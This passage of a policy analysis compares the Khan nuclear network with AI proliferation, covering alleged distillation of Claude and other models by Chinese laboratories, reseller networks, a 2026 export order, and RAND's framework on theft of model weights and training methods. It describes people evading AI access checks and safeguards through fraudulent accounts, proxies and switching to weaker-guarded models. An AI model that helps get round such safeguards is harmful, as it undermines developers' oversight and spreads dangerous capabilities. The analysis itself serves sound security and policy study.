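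His foreign associates soon faced investigation and arrest. A Malaysian police report that February named suppliers in several countries and was the first to identify two Turkish businessmen, according to the Los Angeles Times. South Africa arrested Johan Meyer of TradeFin in September 2004, Germany arrested Tinner in October, and Switzerland arrested Gotthard Lerch in November. Malaysia detained Tahir but had not let the IAEA question him by early 2005. The cases moved slowly, and most of the punishments were light. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, but none had to return to prison, because the sons had already served their time and the father received a suspended sentence.

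### What waiting gained and what it allowed

If the penetration of the network dates from about 2000, intelligence services watched it for roughly three years before they stopped a shipment. They had reasons to wait. An early arrest would have removed one supplier and warned the others, and the CIA still did not know how many workshops and customers there were. Public accusations could also have exposed the people providing the information. The containers at Taranto gave the United States and Britain physical evidence they could show Libya and Pakistan without revealing all their sources. Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda after September 2001 gave Washington another reason to put off confronting Pakistan over Khan.

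Patience led to Libya's disarmament, a confession from Khan, and arrests on several continents. What happened after the seizure also supports the case for keeping quiet. Albright and Hinderstein say that news of the BBC China came out too early, and that members of the network may have destroyed important evidence when they realised investigators had found them.

American intelligence already had some view of the network while it was supplying Libya. Two P-2 centrifuges and the first uranium gas arrived in September 2000, followed by the large cylinder of gas in February 2001. The machine shop arrived in late 2001, the weapon documents around the turn of 2002, and P-2 parts in bulk from December 2002. American intelligence may not have known about each delivery, and nobody outside the agencies can say how complete its picture was. The investigative journalists Collins and Frantz make the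 harshest case against the CIA, accusing it of failing to stop the trade much earlier and then hiding how much damage the network had done.

Waiting did little harm in the case of the hardware sent to Libya, because Libya could not use the machines and the Americans took them away. That was partly luck, and Libya alone is a poor test of the policy. North Korea had engineers who could learn from a sample centrifuge, and no one recovered what it received. Iran had bought most of what it wanted by the time intelligence agencies began to penetrate the network, so the delay that mattered there was in the 1990s, when agencies had suspicions but perhaps not enough evidence to act. How long an agency can safely watch depends a good deal on how capable the customers are and whether it can later recover what they bought.

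### Weapon designs on computers

The centrifuge parts were heavy, and investigators could count them. But the IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. This information included centrifuge drawings and, "more disturbing" to the agency, weapon designs.

Libya said it had received its weapon documents only on paper. But the agency learned from interviews, computer files and information from governments that members of the network had substantial material on making a nuclear weapon. Some had documents on turning highly enriched uranium back into metal, casting and machining it, and testing weapon components. These were more up to date than a related paper that inspectors had found in Iran. Nobody has shown that the network sold the newer files, but several of its members could have.

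Some of the files belonged to the Tinner family. In May 2008 the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced that his government had destroyed the evidence from their case, believed to be about 30,000 documents, to keep it from terrorists or an unauthorised state. Critics suspected that the real purpose was to hide the family's dealings with the CIA, and the Swiss senator Dick Marty asked why the government could not have kept the papers secret instead. Destroying them prevented a leak from the Swiss archives, but it did not affect any copies elsewhere, and it removed evidence that might have helped investigators identify who held them.

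A weapon design is of limited use to a buyer with no fissile material. Libya had weapon documents, but they brought it no closer to a bomb. The same documents would matter much more to a country that already had enriched uranium, and such a country would not need to buy anything large enough for a customs officer to notice.

Inspectors have no good way to find out how many copies exist. When Libya told the IAEA in 2004 that it had handed over every weapon document it had ever had, and that none had been electronic, the agency replied that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove such statements. By then Libya was cooperating fully and letting inspectors go wherever they asked.

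## Distillation of American models by Chinese laboratories, and open release of the results

A company that sells access to an AI model normally keeps the weights on its own servers and sends customers only the model's answers. Distillation needs only those answers. A laboratory sends the teacher model a large set of prompts and trains its student on the prompts and answers together. During training, a program shows the student a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and the student assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. For an answer of n tokens, it tries to reduce the sum

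L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the teacher's tokens, and p is the probability the student assigns to each of them. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. After training on enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

The laboratory never sees the teacher's weights, training data or training methods. It still needs a fairly good model to start from, engineers who can train it, and chips. Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models have been a frequent target, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

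Anthropic considers it unlikely that a student model would inherit its teacher's safeguards, such as refusing to help someone make a biological weapon. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contained little on those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning ability, which improves its performance on nearly every task. The report gives no figures for these experiments.

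Distillation has no good counterpart in nuclear technology. Pakistan could own enriched uranium for years without teaching anyone how to enrich it, but each answer from a model transfers some of its capability. Customers can also ask a model for engineering advice whenever they need it, while Iran's engineers had to save their technical questions for meetings with Khan's middlemen. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build training systems and research new model designs.

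### The allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer commercially in China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

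In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. On 10 September Anthropic published much larger numbers and named seven laboratories.

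| Laboratory (and its models) | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
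| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Part of the rise may come from better detection, and the periods differ so much that the table is little help in judging which laboratory did the most. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over a fortnight, and Alibaba about 1.6 million a day over three months.

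Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and kept exchanges for training. Those customers included a Chinese technology company and someone working with data from a Russian defence agency, who presumably did not intend to send their files to an American company.

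Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies: StepFun and five that Anthropic also accused. The agencies say these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work, a stronger claim than any Anthropic made.

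The Chinese government denies the accusations. Outsiders cannot easily check them, because Anthropic and the other companies hold the evidence, which consists of account records, payment details and network addresses. Anthropic says that it attributed the campaigns with high confidence and that other companies confirmed some of its February findings. But Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It uses the allegations to defend those restrictions, arguing that China's apparent progress without the best chips depends in significant part on copying.

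American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) also asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. It noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. That history weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the copying happened or how well it worked.

### How much distillation explains

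Several companies have separately accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models, so the accusation is fairly well supported. How much the laboratories gained is much less clear. Just Security concluded only that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower", which implies that China would follow fairly fast without it.

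Examples that a developer adds near the end of training can have an effect far out of proportion to their number, so the number of exchanges does not show how much they helped. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 says that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, of which a few billion tokens from American models would be well under a thousandth. But as few as 1,000 examples were enough in some of the cases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could have made a real difference.

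A good test of how much distillation helped would be to train the same starting model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the results. Only the developers of Qwen and Kimi could run that comparison for their models. Anthropic says its own research found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. That shows distillation could have helped them a good deal, but not how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without it. ASIS International quotes an analyst, Qian, who warned that beliefs about China's dependence on American models were shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

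The advisory's section on DeepSeek conflicts with public release dates. It lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, by the blogger thezvi, dates R1 to January 2025. Most of the listed models came out too late for DeepSeek to have trained the original R1 on them: Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

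The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept the V3 name for revisions during the rest of that year. That would explain Claude 3.7 and some of the others, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out months after the period the agencies give, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the original R1, but the mistake weakens one of the agencies' arguments. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of about $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure with the original V3, before most of the listed models existed, so data from them cannot have made that version cheaper to train.

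The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to use it. The advisory apparently lists every model whose outputs the agencies found in use, whether or not the company broke any rules to get them. Other sources support the advisory's general claim, but its lists are poor evidence of which model contributed to which.

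### Kimi K3 as a timed example

The advisory's most useful claim for judging speed is that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the agencies published the advisory 91 days later, on 8 September. Fable 5 was offline for about eighteen of those days, after an American export order. If the agencies are right, Moonshot had at most about ten and a half weeks of access before they reported the extraction.

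The advisory gives no release date for K3, but the model was out by 22 September 2026, since SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi was comparing its new open-weight model with K3 and others. At most fifteen weeks therefore passed between the release of the American model and the release of a Chinese one trained partly on its answers, and the interval could have been much shorter.

The fifteen-week interval shows how quickly a laboratory with a strong model of its own can make use of someone else's, which is a smaller achievement than building one from nothing. It does not show how long K3 took to make. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which takes most of the computing work, and then improve it with much smaller sets of examples. Answers from Fable 5 could have been used in the second stage of training a model that was already well advanced when Fable 5 appeared.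 The claim also does not mean that K3 became as good as Fable 5.

The claim rests on the agencies' word. Anthropic should be well placed to confirm it, but did not do so in its report two days later. Anthropic said that only one of the distillation cases it described involved Fable, and it named Zhipu as the laboratory that had targeted the model's cyber abilities. Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Nearly all the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models, according to Anthropic.

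Both documents could still be right. Anthropic described only selected cases, and Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller without contacting Anthropic. The agencies may also have unpublished intelligence. But K3 is only a provisional measure of speed until someone else confirms where its training data came from.

MiniMax's campaign is firmer evidence of how soon copying can begin. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model before the campaign ended, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Khan's laboratory needed more than two years to enrich any uranium, even with URENCO's drawings.

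### Publication of the weights

A laboratory that distils a model gains a capability only for itself unless it publishes the weights, which makes the model available to anyone with an internet connection and suitable computers. Khan had to win over each government and ship the goods, and several governments refused or hesitated. A laboratory that publishes a model has no contact with most of the people who download it, and they can get it without a negotiated sale or a shipment that could be intercepted.

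Publishing a distilled model is a clear case of secondary proliferation as defined here, provided that distillation contributed much to the model. Anthropic warned in February that if laboratories publish distilled models, the capabilities spread "beyond any single government's control". The laboratory cannot take the model back either. When Libya gave up its programme, American aircraft and ships removed its centrifuges, but the network's electronic designs were probably still on other people's computers. There are far more copies of a popular open-weight model than there ever were of those designs.

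Some of the openly released models perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that the research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the cost. The American agencies say Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, though that alone doesn't establish that those tokens helped train GLM-5.2.

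In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models in general lag about four months behind the frontier, meaning that the best of them can do roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks only.

Safeguards may partly explain the longer end of the British range. If companies protect their models' cyber abilities more heavily than other abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, distillers would have more trouble copying the cyber abilities. Zhipu's experience fits that explanation, although one failed attempt can hardly establish it. Weaker safeguards on a rival's model would also undo much of the benefit, since distillers can switch to that model, as Zhipu did.

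The lag reflects more than distillation. Open-weight developers also do their own research, hire experienced people and read published papers, all of which would shorten the lag even if nobody copied anything. A lag measured from a model's public release also leaves out the time its developer spent using it privately. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not opened to the general public. These speeds all describe models that companies offered for sale, and may not apply to a model that its owner keeps secret.

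A recipient can also distil the published model. A small laboratory that could not get past Anthropic's account checks can do this on its own computers, as often as it likes and without anyone noticing. Braun and Chyba argued that each transfer in a proliferation ring makes the next one easier. Open release has a similar effect, except that the next recipient doesn't have to offer anything in return.

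### Resellers and Khan's front companies

Chinese laboratories cannot open accounts with Anthropic directly, so they buy access through resellers. Uren, drawing on a study by Zilan Qian, describes a supply chain in which some businesses register accounts in bulk, others supply foreign telephone numbers, and others handle payment. Proxy services, which the trade calls transfer stations, pass on customers' requests and hide where they come from. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

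The arrangement is much like Khan's. His traders hid the real customer behind false end-user certificates and often sent several buyers after the same item. Resellers use false identities and replace banned accounts with new ones. Khan's suppliers also served more than one programme. Similarly, when Anthropic banned one group of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another group, which included accounts that had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

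MiniMax came closest to setting up an ordinary front company. Anthropic alleges that it created a reselling business that has no visible connection to its parent and offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect the customers' exchanges for training. If so, people who paid for access to Claude were unknowingly producing training data for MiniMax. Workshops that made parts for Khan often did not know whom they were helping either, though they were paid for their work.

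Khan's trade existed because a few governments wanted centrifuges, while the resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China who want a good AI model and can get Claude for 70% to 90% below the official price. Uren explains that resellers keep prices down partly by using up free trial credits, sharing one subscription among several people, and selling logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included conversations it had bought from such vendors.

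Distillers are therefore only one group of customers, and if every Chinese laboratory stopped buying logs, the resellers would lose some income but the market would survive. The Khan network, by contrast, lost its main customer when Libya disarmed, and investigators could shut down much of it by arresting a few dozen people. Uren doubts that American efforts to disrupt the resale market will achieve much, because it is sophisticated and too profitable.

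Buyers in both markets also have trouble with dishonest sellers. Some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly route requests to a cheaper one, so a laboratory that buys their logs may pay for Claude's answers and get those of a much weaker model. Khan sold used parts and incomplete drawings, and Iran took years to sort out the resulting faults. A laboratory can deal with bad data more easily, since it can test the answers within days and buy elsewhere. To make this harder, the American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, which would be like deliberately supplying faulty parts.

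### The June 2026 export order

The American government briefly tried a much broader control. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. The letter made it illegal to give foreigners, whether abroad or in the United States, access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without a licence. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the ban as applying to "any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees.

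American citizens could in theory keep using the models. But Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were citizens, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users resume using Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the government's letter, which dropped the licence requirement for those organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about users' citizenship.

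The order may have had nothing to do with distillation. ChinaTalk links it to a call in which Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the administration about ways around the model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group was distilling Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with it, and wrote in its September report that it had observed no attempts to distil Mythos 5. The call about safeguards is therefore the more likely explanation.

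The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, although the customer receives no software. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of software that customers use over the internet. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. No court ruled, because Anthropic chose to negotiate.

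Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* gives two examples. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program had spread abroad. By 1996 the government had moved most commercial encryption to milder controls, because it could not stop the spread of mathematics that people had already published. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added rules on software for breaking into computers, but defined it so vaguely that the rules also covered legitimate security work.

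The Khan case supports Sherman's argument up to a point. Pakistan got around controls on physical goods, but it had to pay more and buy parts instead of whole units. Officials seized thousands of centrifuge parts from a ship in 2003, but nobody could do the same with the drawings on the network's computer disks.

A closed AI model falls between the two. It is intangible, but a developer that holds the only copy of the weights can cut off every user within hours, whereas a maker of centrifuge parts could not shut down machines it had already sold. The June order therefore stopped access to Fable 5, and Uren thinks it would probably have prevented Chinese distillation too, but only because it kept everyone else from using the model. It could not affect answers that laboratories had already collected. Such an order also would not affect an open-weight model once people had downloaded it, so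 the encryption precedent fits those models well.

The order's complete cut-off also did harm. Anthropic lost about eighteen days of sales of its best public model, its customers lost their access, and Axios suggested that American companies might become wary of showing what their most capable models could do. Selling only to carefully checked customers would do less harm, but resellers already generate false identity papers and, when those fail, recruit people in poor countries to pass the checks in person.

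Uren considers penalties against particular Chinese companies more promising, because Alibaba has American investors and does business in the United States. But he notes that the Commerce Department planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, and that the administration held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. The United States was lenient with Pakistan for similar reasons while Khan was selling centrifuges.

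## Theft of model weights and of training methods

Distillation produces an imitation of a model, and it works only for laboratories that can get the model's answers. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself, even if its owner has never offered it to customers. Stealing training methods yields no model, but it can teach the thief how to make one. Khan stole methods from URENCO, going home with drawings and a list of suppliers but no enriched uranium.

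### Five classes of attacker

Most later work on protecting weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research institute RAND. They interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. They focused on the weights because these are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the research. Anyone who has them can use the model cheaply and without supervision.

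The weights are also easier to guard than most of a company's other secrets, because the file is very large and few employees need to read it directly. The model's architecture, the design of its neural network, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it.

The study sorts attackers into five classes, each able to do everything the class below it can, and defines five matching security levels. A company at level 3 should probably be able to stop the first three classes.

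| Class and security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and comparable organisations |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most, with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend |

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model and asked the experts how likely each was to work in a single operation. Eight were probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but feasible for a state. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but agreed much less about states, so the estimates are least reliable for states, the attackers who matter most to an international agreement.

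A state can also try more than once, and it needs only one success because nobody can take back a copied file. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

RAND warned in 2024 that adequate protection would need investment far beyond what companies were on course to make. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development and predicts that companies would need government help. Part of the difficulty is that a company selling access to a model has to keep it connected to the internet at all hours, which limits how far it can isolate the computers that hold the weights. A state that had secretly built a forbidden model would have no customers, so it could keep the machines disconnected.

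The companies do not seem to be near level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, puts the frontier developers at roughly level 3. The forum post puts most of them at level 2 or 3. Neither is an audit, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a more recent RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar scale for training methods. It says most frontier developers may already have the protections in the two lowest levels and could begin work on the third. As of 2026, the leading companies can probably stop most criminals, but not a capable state that makes their weights a priority.

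### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

No one appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in a September 2026 advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but distillation does not require the weights. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 methods of theft, so a claim that people have "stolen" frontier models may be true in RAND's sense even if no one has taken the weights.

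The nearest thing to a theft is the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone put the files online, where anyone could download them, and Meta could not get them back. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 130 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

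RAND counts LLaMA among the most capable models of its time and mentions a second leaked model that fits that description less clearly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model whose performance approached that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer to whom it had given early access. The LLaMA leak probably also began with someone Meta had approved. Neither developer was guarding the file as closely as a company guards a model it never shares, so the leaks show how fast weights spread once they are out but little about how hard they are to steal.

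The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by state attackers go undiscovered for years. Companies may also not disclose breaches. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the public did not hear of it until July 2024.

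Some people in the industry seem to have assumed that a thief would reveal a stolen model. The Washington Times (2024) reported an anecdote from Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that had studied AI risks for the State Department. A laboratory's security official had supposedly said that Chinese theft was no concern because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. The story is third-hand, but the mistake is easy to make. A state that used a stolen model only in its own research would have no reason to publish the model's test scores.

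Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, and so recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. The developer would need access to the copy to run this test, so it would not expose a government that keeps the model to itself.

### What a thief still needs

A model with a trillion weights, a size that some open-weight models have reached, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, about what RAND assumed for a frontier model. To run the model, computers must hold the whole file in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of it, so the weights alone require 15 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the thief needs two servers, or 16 chips.

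Sixteen chips together have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 256 after loading the weights. Each conversation or task in progress also needs memory for the text so far. If that takes 5 gigabytes, the pair of servers can handle about 50 tasks at once. A state that wanted the model to do 10,000 tasks at once, perhaps as a staff of programmers, would need 200 such pairs.

| Use of the stolen model | Copies of the weights loaded | Chips |
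|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 tasks at once | 1 | 16 |
| 1,000 tasks at once | 20 | 320 |
| 10,000 tasks at once | 200 | 3,200 |

These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the memory the file takes but somewhat reduce quality, and longer tasks would need more memory. Even so, 16 chips fit in a cupboard, while 3,200 fill a small data centre that draws about 4 megawatts.

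RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. If each of the 10,000 tasks produced 50 tokens a second, the model would write 43 billion tokens a day. At RAND's rate, that would cost up to about $216,000 a day, or $79 million a year, close to the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. A thief would avoid the training cost and could ask the model a few questions for almost nothing, but would still have to pay for the chips and electricity needed to run thousands of tasks at once.

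A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND thinks the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. Khan's customers needed far more than a file and the chips to run it. Libya bought centrifuge parts, a machine shop and training, but never enriched any uranium. Setting up a stolen model would also take skilled engineers, but people all over the world already run open-weight models, so there are many more such engineers than there were centrifuge engineers in 1997.

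Banerjee suggests that a thief might sell the weights to another state for $100 million or more, but doubts that they would be worth that much. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, a buyer could wait and download a similar model. A thief would also struggle to make money by selling public access to the model, since the original developer has more chips and could charge less.

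Both objections are strongest for a model that customers can already use. A covert AI success would be a model that its developer is keeping back. Such a model may have no open equivalent, and Banerjee considers it worth stealing, particularly if it speeds up AI research. A thief could sell copies to several states without needing a stock of surplus machines like the one the Khan network kept in a Dubai warehouse.

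### Why training methods are hard to lock up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, which include much of what "training methods" means here. They cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who keeps up with new methods gets about 2.8 times as much (2^(12/8)) from the same chips after a year, which engineers call a gain in effective compute.

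Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that theft or leaks of such insights could save a rival years of work. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code on many employees' computers, documents, messages, and the memories of researchers and executives. Some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a short conversation. An employee can accidentally reveal one at a conference, and server security will not detect it.

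The study lists 44 ways methods can leak. Participating experts thought attackers of every class, including amateurs, could easily exploit human and organisational weaknesses. By contrast, only states can carry out some of the attacks on weights.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need for their work. At the two highest of its five levels, staff would work in isolated, shielded facilities after government-style vetting, and the company would restrict their travel and communication with outsiders. Companies could not do some of this without government help. The measures would also slow research, because researchers learn a lot from talking to colleagues about problems outside their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say that companies should accept these drawbacks, and they note that a company might sensibly choose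 level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

Compartments did not stop Khan, who ran the work at Kahuta and could see all of it. A covert AI programme would probably also concentrate its knowledge in a few trusted people, and compartments would do little to stop one of them from selling it.

The threefold figure makes what a recipient could do with stolen methods look more certain than it is. A document that describes a training run may save a rival as little work as Fuchs's description of the bomb saved the Soviet team. The rival can learn from it which technique worked, but not necessarily how to recognise the first signs that a run on ten thousand chips is going wrong. However, AI researchers can test a borrowed idea on a small model in days, without building a new industry, so even a bare list of what worked could be valuable. No public experiment has measured how much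 time such a list saves.

### How quickly stolen weights and stolen methods lose value

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while its developer keeps improving its own models. The recipient can use stolen methods in every later model it trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate that allows a rough comparison.

Effective compute is E = A × C, where C is the computing a developer uses and A is the efficiency of its methods. Suppose a follower has a quarter of the leader's chips and methods that are two years out of date. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the follower's methods are one-eighth as efficient as the leader's, so the best model it can train by itself has 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, of the leader's effective compute. The table gives the follower's best model as a fraction of the leader's newest one, assuming that both sides' chip counts stay fixed and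 the leader keeps improving its methods at the same rate.

| What the follower does | At first | After 16 months | After 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing and keeps pace in research | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Steals the weights and uses that model | 1 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Steals the methods and keeps pace afterwards | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Steals the methods and then learns nothing new | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/128 |

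For the first 16 months, a follower gains more from stealing the model than from stealing the methods. After that, a follower who stole the methods and kept up with research has better models, and after 40 months the stolen model is no better than what the follower could have trained alone. If both sides keep buying chips at the same rate, the stolen weights fall behind even sooner, and the other ratios do not change.

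The calculation favors methods by assuming that a follower can use them immediately and to full effect, which the Soviet and British experience with American bomb designs makes doubtful. The last row of the table also shows that methods become outdated if the recipient has nobody able to improve on them. Iran's engineers eventually redesigned the P-2's rotor and built better centrifuges. Libya's engineers could not have done so, and a recipient with as little expertise in AI would be better off stealing a finished model.

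Effective compute is also a poor guide to danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2030, however far the frontier has moved, much as a bomb of the 1945 design would still destroy a city. Stolen weights therefore stay useful longer to someone who wants to do harm than to a state racing its rivals.

Weights and methods are not wholly separate, and which of them a thief takes matters less as models get better at AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Banerjee thinks the weights would reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief might learn the methods by asking the model. He also imagines a model that makes its owner's AI research five times faster. Whoever stole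 that model could use it to develop their own methods, so it would still be useful after it had fallen behind the frontier.

### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI methods took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined the company in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains large models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files. Prosecutors' figures for the number of files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000, depending on the stage of the case. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files did not include model weights and were comparable to plans for an enrichment plant.

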